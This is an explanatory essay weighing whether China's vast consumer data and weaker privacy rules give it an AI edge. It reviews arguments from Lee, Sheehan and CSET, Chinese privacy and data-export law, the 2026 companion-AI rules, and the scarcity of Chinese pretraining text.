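# Does China's data abundance and weaker privacy protection give it an AI advantage?

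## The claim that data favours China, and the main replies

AI models learn from data, and China's 1.4 billion people produce a great deal of it when they use their phones to pay, travel, order food and chat. Since about 2017, many investors, officials and researchers have concluded that this gives China an AI advantage over the United States. They thought the advantage was greater because Chinese law did little to stop companies from collecting personal data. Other researchers have disputed the conclusion for almost as long. The debate was first about shopping recommendations, face recognition and self-driving cars, and by 2026 it had moved on to language models and robots.

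### Training data and labels

Training data are the examples from which a model learns, such as text, photographs, speech recordings and purchase records. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer. It repeats this millions or billions of times. A model trained on few examples picks up coincidental patterns. If every cow in the photographs stands on grass, for instance, it may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. A larger and more varied collection removes such coincidences and includes rare cases, such as a cyclist without lights.

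But extra data helps less as a dataset grows. In many tasks, a model's error falls by a roughly constant fraction each time the data double, so the second million examples help much less than the first. China has about four times the population of the United States, and four times the data is only two doublings. That would be a useful gain, but population alone doesn't show that data favours China.

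Most of the uses people had in mind in the late 2010s also needed labelling, or annotation, in which someone adds to each example the answer the model should learn. A street photograph is of little use for training a driving system until a worker has outlined the pedestrians in it. The work is slow, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, has hubs that employ thousands of people to do it, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff report from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

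Some data come already labelled. If a shopping app recommends shoes and the customer buys them, the purchase serves as a label, as does the repayment of a loan that a lending model approved. A company that can see both its prediction and what the customer then did gets labelled examples without paying people to label them, which is a large part of why mobile payments feature so heavily in the argument that data favours China.

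### The Saudi Arabia of data

An early version of that case appeared in July 2017, a week after the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. South China Morning Post's *China's AI industry has this one huge advantage over the US* (2017) reported that China had 730 million internet users, and that the messaging app WeChat had almost 940 million users and the shopping site Taobao more than 420 million active buyers. Alibaba owns both Taobao and the newspaper. Bike-rental firms tracked riders by GPS and learned how they commuted. Zhijin Xia, a partner at the venture-capital firm Vertex, told the newspaper that data protection posed little policy risk for the foreseeable future.

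Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who had become a venture investor, made the argument famous in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), which called China the Saudi Arabia of an age where data are the new oil. According to an account of a talk published by Stanford Engineering, the breakthrough in deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large collections of examples, was by then nine years old. Lee thought the technology "reasonably well understood" and said that most applications needed competent young engineers rather than stars. The rest of his argument depends on this view, because if the methods are widely known and capable engineers are plentiful, data are the scarce resource.

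China then has more of the ingredients, and Lee thought they were better too. Its consumers use their phones for more of their daily lives than Americans do, so each of them generates richer data, according to Fortune's (2018) summary of his book. Tencent, which owns WeChat, got users to link the app to their bank accounts, and *China's oceans of everyday data* (Coyne 2020) describes how a single app came to hold messages, payments, maps and games. This record shows what people eat and where and how they travel, and Lee considered it far more valuable than the likes and clicks that American companies collect, according to a summary by the business writer Towson (2023). In an interview with the China-Britain Business Council (CBBC), he said Tencent and Alibaba had more than a hundred times as much payment data as PayPal and probably ten times as much as Mastercard or Visa. Low wages also let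 companies label raw recordings cheaply to turn them into usable examples. There was little resistance over privacy, which Lee thought Chinese users were more willing to trade for convenience, and he told CBBC that both companies and the state could easily gather data that were hard to get in the West. He did expect China to eventually pass a weaker version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

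In a 2018 talk reported in NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, Lee thought China could pass the United States in as little as two years. Seven years later, *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard comparison of 25 countries, placed China first in data but still gave the United States a considerable lead in AI because of its money, computing power and algorithms. So a lead in data, if China had one, did not bring a lead in AI on Lee's schedule. This is an imperfect test of the data argument, because Lee also counted on China's fierce business competition and on state support.

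Matt Pottinger and David Feith, who had both worked on China policy in the first Trump administration, focused instead on the direction in which data flow in *The Most Powerful Data Broker in the World Is Winning the War* (The New York Times, 2021). They argued that a series of new laws under Xi Jinping was walling Chinese data off from the world, extending Chinese power over data held elsewhere and putting foreign companies in China in a legal bind, while China absorbed other countries' data by legal and illegal means. On this view, China could gain even if American companies held more data in total, because only China could draw on both its own data and other countries'. Pottinger and Feith had a broad range of data in mind, including health records, genetic sequences, supply-chain records and images from phones, drones and cars.

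They also wrote that locking up Chinese data alone would hobble Beijing's rivals. This is the weaker half of the argument because it assumes that the rivals need the data. Qiang Yang, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, had told the South China Morning Post in 2017 that most data collected in China would be of no use outside it. The other half, the intake of foreign data, is a serious espionage concern even if no one trains a model on the data, since a spy can use a stolen personnel file as it is. It is unclear how deliberate the intake is. In April 2026, Lin (2026) described a systematic, state-directed effort to turn data into advantages in intelligence, economics and AI in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. At the same hearing, the trade-policy consultant Nigel Cory (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*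 that public evidence cannot settle whether Chinese companies expand abroad to gather data for the state or gather data as a by-product of expanding. Cory added that the difference matters less than it seems, because Chinese law lets the state demand the data either way.

### Five dimensions instead of one

Two years before that essay, Matt Sheehan objected to the idea that a country can simply have "more" data. Sheehan was a fellow at MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), he compared data to labour, where workers' skills and their ability to move to where the jobs are matter as much as their number. He split data into quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access, and asked who led on each.

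Sheehan thought it misleading to see the quantity of data as China's greatest strength. WeChat had drawn on China's 800 million internet users to reach 1.1 billion users, but had hardly spread abroad. Facebook had 2.3 billion users despite a far smaller home market. Chinese companies could grow faster on domestic users alone, but American companies could potentially reach more people. South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage* (2019) scored quantity as a tie.

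Sheehan used "depth" to mean how many aspects of a person's behaviour the data capture. He put China ahead on depth for much the same reason as Lee. Tencent, Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan had data on their users' bike trips, meals and appointments, while American companies knew what their users searched for and "liked" but much less about the rest of their day.

Sheehan gave the United States the lead in quality, which covers both accuracy and tidy storage. Suppose a Chinese agency trains a model on past pollution records to forecast days of extreme smog. If the records are wrong, the model learns the wrong correlations, and Sheehan considered such errors common in Chinese data sets, public and private. American hospitals, companies and government offices had also switched to digital records earlier. This matters because a medical model can be trained on a consistent database of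 symptoms and diagnoses, but not on thousands of handwritten slips. Lee and Xia had both claimed quality for China, but they meant the rich record of offline life, which Sheehan counts as depth. The dispute is therefore partly about what "quality" means, though the disagreement over accuracy and storage is substantive.

Sheehan also gave the United States the advantage in data diversity, because its population is mixed and its large companies have users worldwide. A face-recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces may do badly in Ethiopia or Norway, and speech recognition has the same trouble with accents. He saw one Chinese strength in diversity, which is that the country's companies have detailed data on consumers ranging from the rich of Shanghai to poor farmers in Guizhou. That might help them in other emerging markets, where American companies have many users but know less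 about each.

Finally, access concerned data from public spaces. China led here through its street cameras and deals that let companies such as Alibaba use city data, while some American cities were banning face recognition. But Sheehan warned that many of the cameras did not use AI and that the systems often could not store or combine what they recorded.

Each country therefore leads on two dimensions and they tie on one, but this tally doesn't show that they are evenly matched. Sheehan called his assessment a relatively subjective snapshot and asked readers for ways to measure the five dimensions. He also didn't weight the dimensions, and probably couldn't have, because their importance depends on the product. Depth matters far more for a food-delivery app in Chengdu than for a translation service with customers in fifty countries.

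Sheehan's last and most far-reaching caveat was that data could lose value relative to advanced chips and research talent if programs learned to generate their own. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, had already mastered the board game Go on data it generated itself in simulated play. If such methods spread, they could be the kind of breakthrough that Lee's case assumed would not happen.

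### Where the oil comparison fails

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 study of data for military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues mainly that a data advantage depends on the application. It calls comparisons of countries' total data oversimplified. The country that first has data for a given application in digital form, cleaned, labelled and ready to train a model, can move faster on that application but gains no particular advantage on the next one.

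The military case shows how narrow the benefit can be. Beijing can requisition commercial data for its armed forces in a way that Washington cannot, but CSET thought this unlikely to speed up Chinese weapons development, because military systems need data from the environment in which they will operate and little of what a commercial model has learned carries over. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the study by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a self-driving tank. Millions of hours of city driving teach a model about lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians who mostly obey the rules, none of which a tank would encounter when crossing a ploughed field under fire.

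A country's data cannot be added up like its oil reserves, because data sets are not interchangeable in the way that barrels of oil largely are. Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, said that data are not "a general-purpose resource". Burning oil also uses it up, whereas a file can train many models and costs almost nothing to copy. Oil's location limits who can extract it, but holders of data must rely on secrecy or law to keep others out. Pottinger and Feith therefore have a point that restricting access to data matters more than how much a country holds, though their own comparison with oil tends to hide this. Data do resemble oil in needing to be refined. Crude oil will not run a car, and unlabelled, badly formatted records are of little use for training a model.

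Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, called the comparison of data to oil "seriously flawed" in 2019. The South China Morning Post reported that she worried American lawmakers would avoid privacy laws for fear of handicapping their own companies. The comparison was still in use in August 2026, when Xinhua, China's state news agency, asked how data become the "new oil" of the AI era in *China promotes coordinated development of data industry, artificial intelligence*.

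### The positions in 2026

Some analysts still see a broad Chinese advantage. Rosenbach and colleagues rank China first in data. Diane Staheli, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a "structural data advantage" in the testimony *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Staheli attributes it to looser privacy rules, data collected by the state, and Beijing's power to make companies and institutes share data. But Staheli's examples are narrower than the phrase suggests: face recognition, crowd analysis, vehicle and drone tracking, and consumer profiling. A lead in these areas would be real, but it would be weak evidence of an advantage in models that write software.

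Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group comes close to saying that China has no real data advantage. In *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times analysis by Pierson and Wang (August 2026), Lu says that departments and companies keep their data in separate silos, and that Chinese laboratories struggle to find enough useful data. Lu sees this as one reason why the laboratories rely so heavily on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. (Distillation is also cheap, so its popularity is imperfect evidence of a shortage.) Pierson and Wang add that the Chinese government believes better training data help to keep the United States ahead. China's low-cost labelling was once an advantage but has become something of a handicap. American data companies now recruit mathematicians to annotate proofs and lawyers to mark up briefs, and a Chinese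 government plan calls for a move from cheap manual labelling to expert work. Within China, *The Structural Flaws Haunting China's AI Rollout* (2026), a commentary in the business magazine Caixin, also criticises "a blind worship of data scale".

The remaining position is that China has an advantage only in certain kinds of data. The staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argue that public text no longer gives anyone much advantage and that the scarce data are now held inside companies and machines. An earlier commission paper, *Two Loops* (2026), describes how cheap AI in Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots generates such data. Analysts quoted by Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*, instead see Chinese-language text as a "more winnable" arena for Beijing, though they too mention scarcity and poor quality.

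These camps disagree about privacy. Staheli argues that loose rules let Chinese companies feed faces, location histories and video into their models. Cory, at the same hearing, described a legal system that burdens companies with duties to classify, protect and localise data and leaves only the state unconstrained. If Cory is right, weak protection against the government does not necessarily give companies more data.

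Analysts also disagree about how much domestic data still matters when language models learn from text from the global web. Data from a billion WeChat users is a large asset to a company training a recommendation system, but its value to a model already trained on most of the public internet is much less clear.

The last dispute is over whether China can pool data held by different companies. Staheli thinks that Beijing can compel companies to combine their data, formally or informally. Lu sees the data as siloed, and *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, found that both silos and local protectionism were hindering the state's ambitions. Of the three positions, the case for an advantage in factory and robot data depends most on pooling, because those data start out scattered across thousands of companies. Beijing founded the National Data Administration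 in 2023 to build a national data market. The agency wants government, businesses and universities to share their data, and its plan calls for China to be a data powerhouse by the end of 2028.

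## Whether weak privacy protection gives Chinese companies more data

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, distinguishes between privacy from the state and privacy from companies. A country can offer little of one and a fair amount of the other. In China, for instance, police film the streets with few practical limits, but a shopping app that copies its users' contact lists breaks the law. Police footage helps Chinese AI companies only if the police share it.

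In 2018, the head of Baidu said, much as Kai-Fu Lee did, that Chinese users would readily trade privacy for convenience. His remark drew an angry response in China. In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia (2024) argues that a government that built a massive surveillance state also enacted and enforced privacy laws partly because its leadership gains legitimacy by posing as the protector of citizens against intrusive companies. If so, the government has a reason to restrain companies even while it conducts mass surveillance itself.

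### Police video and face recognition

The best evidence that surveillance helps companies comes from Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022). They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition software and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those the companies had won. A company that analyses street video for the police gets access to the video and can also use it to train a model for shops. One contract, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images.

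A police contract may help a company for reasons other than data, since it also brings money, reputation and official contacts. The economists therefore compared police contracts with one another. They called a contract "data-rich" if the police force's prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had more high-resolution cameras per head than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then counted the software products each company registered with the government before and after its first police contract.

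Economists call this a triple-difference design because it combines three comparisons: before and after a contract, between companies that won contracts at different times, and between data-rich and data-scarce contracts. The last comparison removes any benefit that all police contracts bring equally. After allowing for industry-wide trends, companies had registered about 5.8 more commercial products three years after a data-scarce contract than just before it, and about 7.7 more after a data-rich one. The difference of about 1.9 products equals 20.2% of the earlier level, and Beraja and colleagues attribute it to the data. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9%.

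Prefectures with many cameras could also be richer or better connected, so the economists controlled for local income and contract size, left out Beijing and Shanghai, and left out contracts from a company's home province. The result still held, and the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. This is fairly convincing evidence that the data had a causal effect.

The effect is modest compared with the rise of 5.8 products that followed even contracts that provided little data. Some of that rise may also come from data, since a city with few cameras still has video, but the study can't separate the effect of data from the effects of money and contacts. The economists inferred companies' access to data from the number of cameras, without seeing which files the companies received. They also counted products without measuring how accurate they were, and the program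 that sorted products into commercial and government software had a median accuracy of only 72%. Chinese companies have ranked near the top in accuracy tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so their products were probably not poor, but those rankings don't measure how much police video contributed.

The study also compares Chinese companies only with each other, so it cannot show whether they have an advantage over American or European ones. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reported that Yang's research had found a possible "inherent and decisive advantage" over democracies in face recognition, but the published study raises that possibility only as a question.

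All the contracts predate the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general privacy law, which took effect in November 2021. The PIPL restricts images from cameras in public places to public security uses unless the people in them give separate consent, meaning consent specifically to another use. As written, this bars a contractor from using police video to train a system for a shop. It is less clear whether the contractor may resell a model it has already trained on the video for the police.

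### What the law asks of an AI developer

The PIPL lets a company process personal information only on a fixed list of grounds, mainly consent. The others include carrying out a contract with the person, meeting a legal duty and responding to a public-health emergency. European law has a "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company proceed without consent if its interests outweigh the person's. Meta relied on it in 2025 when it began training AI on Europeans' public posts. The PIPL has no such ground, so a Chinese developer that wants to train on private messages or purchase records will usually need consent. It needs separate consent for sensitive information, which includes faces and other biometrics, health, religion, bank accounts, a person's movements, and anything about a child under 14.

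The law is much more permissive about information that is already public. A company may process it "within a reasonable scope" unless the person objects, and needs consent only if the use would significantly affect that person's rights. The PIPL doesn't say whether copying millions of people's posts to train a model is reasonable, which leaves developers considerable room. (Copyright and content rules may still stand in the way.)

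The law doesn't apply to anonymised data, but the standard for anonymity is strict. Conventus Law's *China Data Protection And Cybersecurity* describes draft guidance from 2025 under which data counts as anonymous only if nobody can single a person out from it, link records about the same person, or infer facts about them. A table of daily bus journeys by district could meet that standard, but a year of someone's conversations with a chatbot probably could not, even without the name, because people mention their jobs, streets and relatives.

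China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers that offer such services to the public to train on data from lawful sources. If the data include personal information, developers must obtain consent or rely on another ground in existing law, so the measures add little to the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). A more detailed national standard, in force since November 2025 and translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets out procedures for keeping personally identifiable information out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how fast they release new models.

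Some industries may face tighter limits. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2026) reports that financial regulators are drafting AI guidelines that would prohibit banks and insurers from using personal information as training data. Taken literally, the ban would stop a bank from training a lending model on its customers' repayment records unless it anonymised them first. Lee's side of the debate had considered such records especially valuable.

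The Data Security Law (DSL), in force since September 2021, protects the state's interests more than the individual's. Ministries and local governments list the "important" data in their fields, broadly data whose leak or alteration could endanger national security, the economy or public health. "Core" data, which bear on national security and vital parts of the economy, come under stricter control. Under rules for cars that took effect in October 2021, video of a car's surroundings counts as important if it shows faces or number plates. A carmaker may still train a driving system on the video in China, but it must put someone in charge of the video's security, assess the risks regularly and report to the authorities.

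China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) restricts government bodies less than companies. Agencies can process personal information without consent to carry out their legal duties, and they don't have to inform the person if doing so would hinder the work. A company that commits a serious violation risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its yearly revenue, while an agency mainly faces an order from its superiors to correct the problem. These exceptions help the police collect data, but a company still needs a contract to access it.

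### How strictly regulators enforce it

The ride-hailing company Didi received the largest penalty. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), more than 4% of its revenue in the previous year. Didi had collected, among much other data, about 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and 107 million face-recognition records from passengers. But the regulator opened its investigation two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and also cited national security problems that it didn't describe. The fine is therefore weaker evidence of how China treats an ordinary privacy violation than a fine of that size would otherwise be.

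Routine enforcement is broad but mild. Regulators issued notices to nearly 4,000 apps, mini-programs and software components in 2025, Conventus Law reports, mostly for collecting too much data or collecting it without proper permission. They usually set a deadline to fix the problem, and app stores may remove apps that miss it. In May 2025 a centre under the Ministry of Public Security named 35 offending apps, including the chatbots of Zhipu and Moonshot, two leading Chinese AI companies. It found that Zhipu's app collected more data than users had authorised, and that Moonshot's collected data more often than its functions required.

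Thousands of notices suggest that the regulator is active, but also that many companies still collect data first and fix violations later. Cory's description of companies burdened by legal duties matches the written law well. Staheli's description of loose rules fits the 2010s better than the 2020s, though it is still partly true because penalties are mild. A company that must delete data after a warning may already have trained a model on it, and removing what a model has learned is much harder than deleting a file.

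Under Chinese rules in force since June 2025, a company may not make face recognition the only way to verify a person if another method would work, and it must register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. These rules restrict face recognition, the field in which surveillance data have shown a measurable benefit.

The government is easing privacy rules for small companies. Since September 2026, those that handle data on fewer than 100,000 people have had simpler notice and consent procedures and less frequent audits. This helps start-ups comply, but does little to give them the vast datasets that the argument for a Chinese advantage depends on.

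### What may leave the country

Data localization starts with storage. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and large banks, must keep the personal and important data they collect in China on servers there. So must companies whose holdings of personal information exceed a size set by the regulator. Sending a copy abroad then requires further steps, which China relaxed in March 2024:

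| What a company sends abroad in a calendar year | What it must do first |
|---|---|
| Any important data, ordinary personal data on at least 1 million people, or sensitive data on at least 10,000 | Pass a security assessment by the internet regulator |
| Ordinary personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | File a standard contract with the foreign recipient or obtain a certificate |
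| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of these |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to export any amount of data. For other companies, the 2024 rules raised the threshold at least tenfold from the previous 100,000 people's ordinary data, counted over as much as two years. The rules also exempt data that a company must send abroad for a hotel booking, an online purchase or the management of its staff. And they let free-trade zones, which are districts with lighter rules for business, publish lists of the data that still need one of these procedures. Companies in the zone can export anything else without them. Tianjin and Beijing published their lists in 2024.

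China still enforces its rules on sending personal data abroad. In September 2025, Chinese police announced a penalty for Dior's Shanghai arm, which had sent customers' data to France without an assessment, a contract or a certificate.

Data localization can hold back foreign rivals, though it gives Chinese companies no new data. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla take its driving video abroad, while the US government would not let Tesla train its system in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese streets that it found online. A Chinese carmaker with its engineers and computers in China did not have this problem.

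But data localization rules also restrict Chinese companies. A laboratory that rents computers in Malaysia to use chips that American export controls keep out of China can't freely send its Chinese users' data there. A company with customers in fifty countries has to keep part of its data separate from the rest. Localization therefore helps companies that collect data, train models and sell in China much more than those that want to compete worldwide.

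### The comparison with American law

The United States has long lacked a general federal privacy law. Federal laws cover particular fields, such as health records and credit reports, and about twenty states had passed broader laws by 2025. Outside these laws, an American company can often train on its customers' data without asking each of them, if it doesn't deceive them about it. On paper, China gives people more protection from companies than American federal law does.

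American law is stricter in some respects. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before recording the geometry of a person's face, and lets people sue companies that don't comply. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law. A federal rule requires companies to get separate, verifiable parental consent before disclosing a child's information for AI training, according to Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025). Most companies had until April 2026 to comply.

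The United States has also begun to control exports of data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* describes a December 2024 Justice Department rule that restricts certain transfers of personal data to "countries of concern", which include China. The rule targets the transfers that worried Pottinger and Feith, but it does not stop American companies from training on the same data in the United States.

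Companies' freedom to use their customers' data gives little reason to expect China to have an AI advantage. China's police data is a stronger reason, but the benefit went to the companies that won police contracts.

### Chat logs and the 2026 rules on humanlike AI

Developers can learn from chatbot conversations what people want and where a model fails. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, according to Caixin Global. Nearly all Chinese consumer AI products trained on conversations by default and let users opt out, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. This followed national standards but was in tension with the PIPL, which requires explicit consent. The default gave Chinese developers no special advantage, because OpenAI also trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, and Anthropic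 adopted a similar policy in 2025.

In late December 2025, the internet regulator proposed much stricter rules for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. The draft would bar providers from training on users' conversations without separate consent. People rarely change default settings, so switching from opt-out to opt-in can remove most of the data. Geopolitechs expected such data to become almost impossible to obtain.

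The draft's definition was also broad enough to cover most chatbots. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) called the clause a major blow to companies and "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely". Matt Sheehan, the second author, had earlier split data into five dimensions.

The Chinese government published its final rules on human-like AI interaction in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Summaries of the clause on training data differ. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by the law firm Han Kun, says that providers need separate consent for the data they use in training, and that the industry's opt-out practice may have to change. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the clause as a ban on training with sensitive data and doesn't mention the exception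 for consent.

The text of the rules is narrower than either summary. Article 16, translated in full in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires providers to get separate consent only when they train on conversation data that count as sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the same interpretation. The rules also apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, which produce much of the most useful data for a general model.

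Suppose a woman tells her AI companion about her depression and then asks it to recommend a film. The provider needs separate consent to train on the first message because it concerns her health. Article 16 doesn't require separate consent for the second, although the PIPL's ordinary rules still apply if the message can identify her. If she asks a work assistant about her depression, the new rules don't apply, but the PIPL still requires separate consent. The final clause therefore largely repeats existing law for products in which sensitive messages are especially common.

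It could still keep companion apps from using a lot of data. A provider must either separate the sensitive messages from the rest, which no program does perfectly, or ask every user for consent. A provider with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must also submit a safety assessment that covers how it handles training data. The rules set fines of at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but these apply only where no other law sets a penalty. The PIPL covers the misuse of sensitive information, and its fines are far larger.

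Li reports that some large platforms suspended their role-play characters around the time the rules took effect. Li attributes this to the new duties as a whole, which include protecting minors and intervening when a user is in distress, so the suspensions are weak evidence of how much the training clause alone burdens platforms.

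## Whether language models made domestic data matter less

China's consent rules govern what a company may do with its own users' records. But language models learn mostly from public text, which a lab in any country can download. For these models, the number of people who use a company's apps matters less than the amount of good text the company can collect, and China is much weaker on text.

### What pretraining needs

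Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. A program shows the model a passage and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", for example, the program adjusts the model's numbers to make "Paris" more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict well, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

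Language models are pretrained to predict the next word in a text, and the text already contains that word, so nobody has to label it. That removes two advantages Kai-Fu Lee counted on, cheap annotators and customers whose purchases serve as labels. Payment records are also of little use in pretraining, because even a million food orders contain hardly any information about subjects such as chemistry.

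Many pretraining collections start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Developers remove duplicates and advertisements, add code, books and scientific papers, and sometimes publish the result. This helps developers in smaller countries such as South Korea, which has about 52 million people. The Korean model described in *Motif 3* (2026) was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from collections published by the American chipmaker Nvidia. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the planned training text of another Korean model was 73% English in the first stage and 90% in the last. The developers of these models didn't need a large population to get the text, although this doesn't show that Korean models match the best.

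### How much of the web is Chinese

Estimates of how much web text is in Chinese differ widely. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026), citing the tracker W3Techs, puts Chinese at 1.3% of global web content and English at 49%. *How China's tech companies cope with poor data quality* (2024), from the China consultancy Sinolytics, puts Chinese at 5.2% of Common Crawl and English at 43.2%. Wang and Zhi's *推动AI高质量数据集建设* (2024), from a government research institute, cites both 1.3% and 4.8% as evidence of the same shortage of Chinese text.

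The figures differ because W3Techs counts websites, while Common Crawl counts the pages its crawler collected. W3Techs therefore gives a news portal with a million pages the same weight as a restaurant's single-page site. Common Crawl's figure is closer to what a developer can train on. English is about eight times as plentiful as Chinese by Common Crawl's measure and nearly forty times by W3Techs'. Neither figure covers text inside apps or measures quality.

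The quality of Chinese text is a further problem. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) pooled existing open collections of Chinese text and used a model to score each passage for educational value from 0 to 5. Only 1.5% scored above 4, and another 16% scored between 3 and 4. A small model trained on the passages that passed an earlier version of this filter did clearly better on Chinese exams than one trained on a random sample of the same size. Pass rates are low in English too. FineWeb-Edu, an English collection built with a similar filter, discarded about 92% of its source text, but English developers can discard more because they have more text to start with.

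### Why Chinese text is scarce

Chinese speakers make up nearly a fifth of the world's internet users, but Chinese text makes up only 5% of Common Crawl. One cause is that much of what they write never reaches the open web. Tencent and ByteDance, which own WeChat and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), don't share the apps' data with outside developers. Sinolytics notes that the two companies can train on this data themselves, while start-ups cannot. Chinese law doesn't ban all scraping, but a start-up that copies a platform's data to build a substitute for that platform risks a claim of unfair competition.

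The platforms' text doesn't seem to be decisive, however. Many of China's strongest models come from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, none of which owns a large social network.

Some public text has also disappeared. An essay reposted in HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025) reports that Chinese-language sites fell from 4.3% of websites in 2013 to 1.3%. China's highest court posted 23 million rulings online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023. The lost rulings matter more than their word count suggests because they are long, carefully written and full of reasoning about facts. Public health data are also largely closed to developers.

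Books and journals could fill part of the gap if more of them were digital. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has urged the authorities to digitise historical archives, old manuscripts and scientific literature. The American company Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut them up and scanned them. Chinese publishers have started to resist the use of their books for AI training. The Next Web describes a new translation from Huaxia Publishing House that carries a warning against it.

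The warning has some legal basis. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, write that China has no clear general exception allowing developers to copy protected works for training. Rights-holders can sue for damages and an order to stop, but they may struggle to prove that a model was trained on their books, because China has no uniform procedure for making developers disclose training data. American developers face lawsuits too, so copyright puts China at much less of a disadvantage than its closed platforms do.

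Censorship also removes text. Under the national standard in force since November 2025, developers of public services are to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, categories that include political offences. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that automatically deleted passages with "inappropriate vocabulary" from a large Chinese collection. Nobody has published how much text such rules remove. They probably affect the range of views in the text more than its volume. Sinolytics cites an Alibaba white paper's complaint that the values reflected in Chinese text are not diverse enough.

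English text is also becoming harder to collect. Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, reports that websites blocked crawlers from 20–33% of the tokens in the best and most-used web text in 2024, up from less than 3% a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI projected that developers would exhaust public text between 2026 and 2032, according to Fortune (2024). For now, American and Chinese laboratories both draw heavily on the English web, but its size will matter less if everyone runs out of public text.

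### The official claim that Chinese data dominate

Some analysts in Chen reasonably call Chinese-language text "more winnable", since China can build collections of it without foreign chips. The Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily gave the subject a full page in July 2026. The government also wants cultural influence, which does not require a lead in AI.

Some evidence suggests that better Chinese data help. Liu and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence found that a small model trained on 10 billion tokens of their mixed Chinese and English collection did about as well as one trained on 30 billion tokens of a leading English collection. But the tests included two Chinese exams, for which an English collection is poor preparation. The academy also published its collection, so American laboratories can use it.

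A much bolder claim is that most Chinese models already train mainly on Chinese data. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, made it at a State Council press conference on 14 August 2025. According to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025), he said that Chinese-language data made up more than 60% of the training data of most domestic models, and up to 80% for some. Xinhua's *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period* (2025) confirms the event and his post. GMT8 Press' *The proportion of Chinese data used for training AI models* (2025) wrongly credits the claim to the National Bureau of Statistics.

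Neither account of the claim lists the models or explains how officials measured the share. "Most models" could include hundreds of small systems that banks, hospitals and ministries adapted from larger ones, so the claim could be true without applying to the few models that compete with American ones. It is also unclear whether the figure covers pretraining or only the later, much smaller stages of training. Even if the figure were right for every model, it would not show that the developers' choice of training data made their models better.

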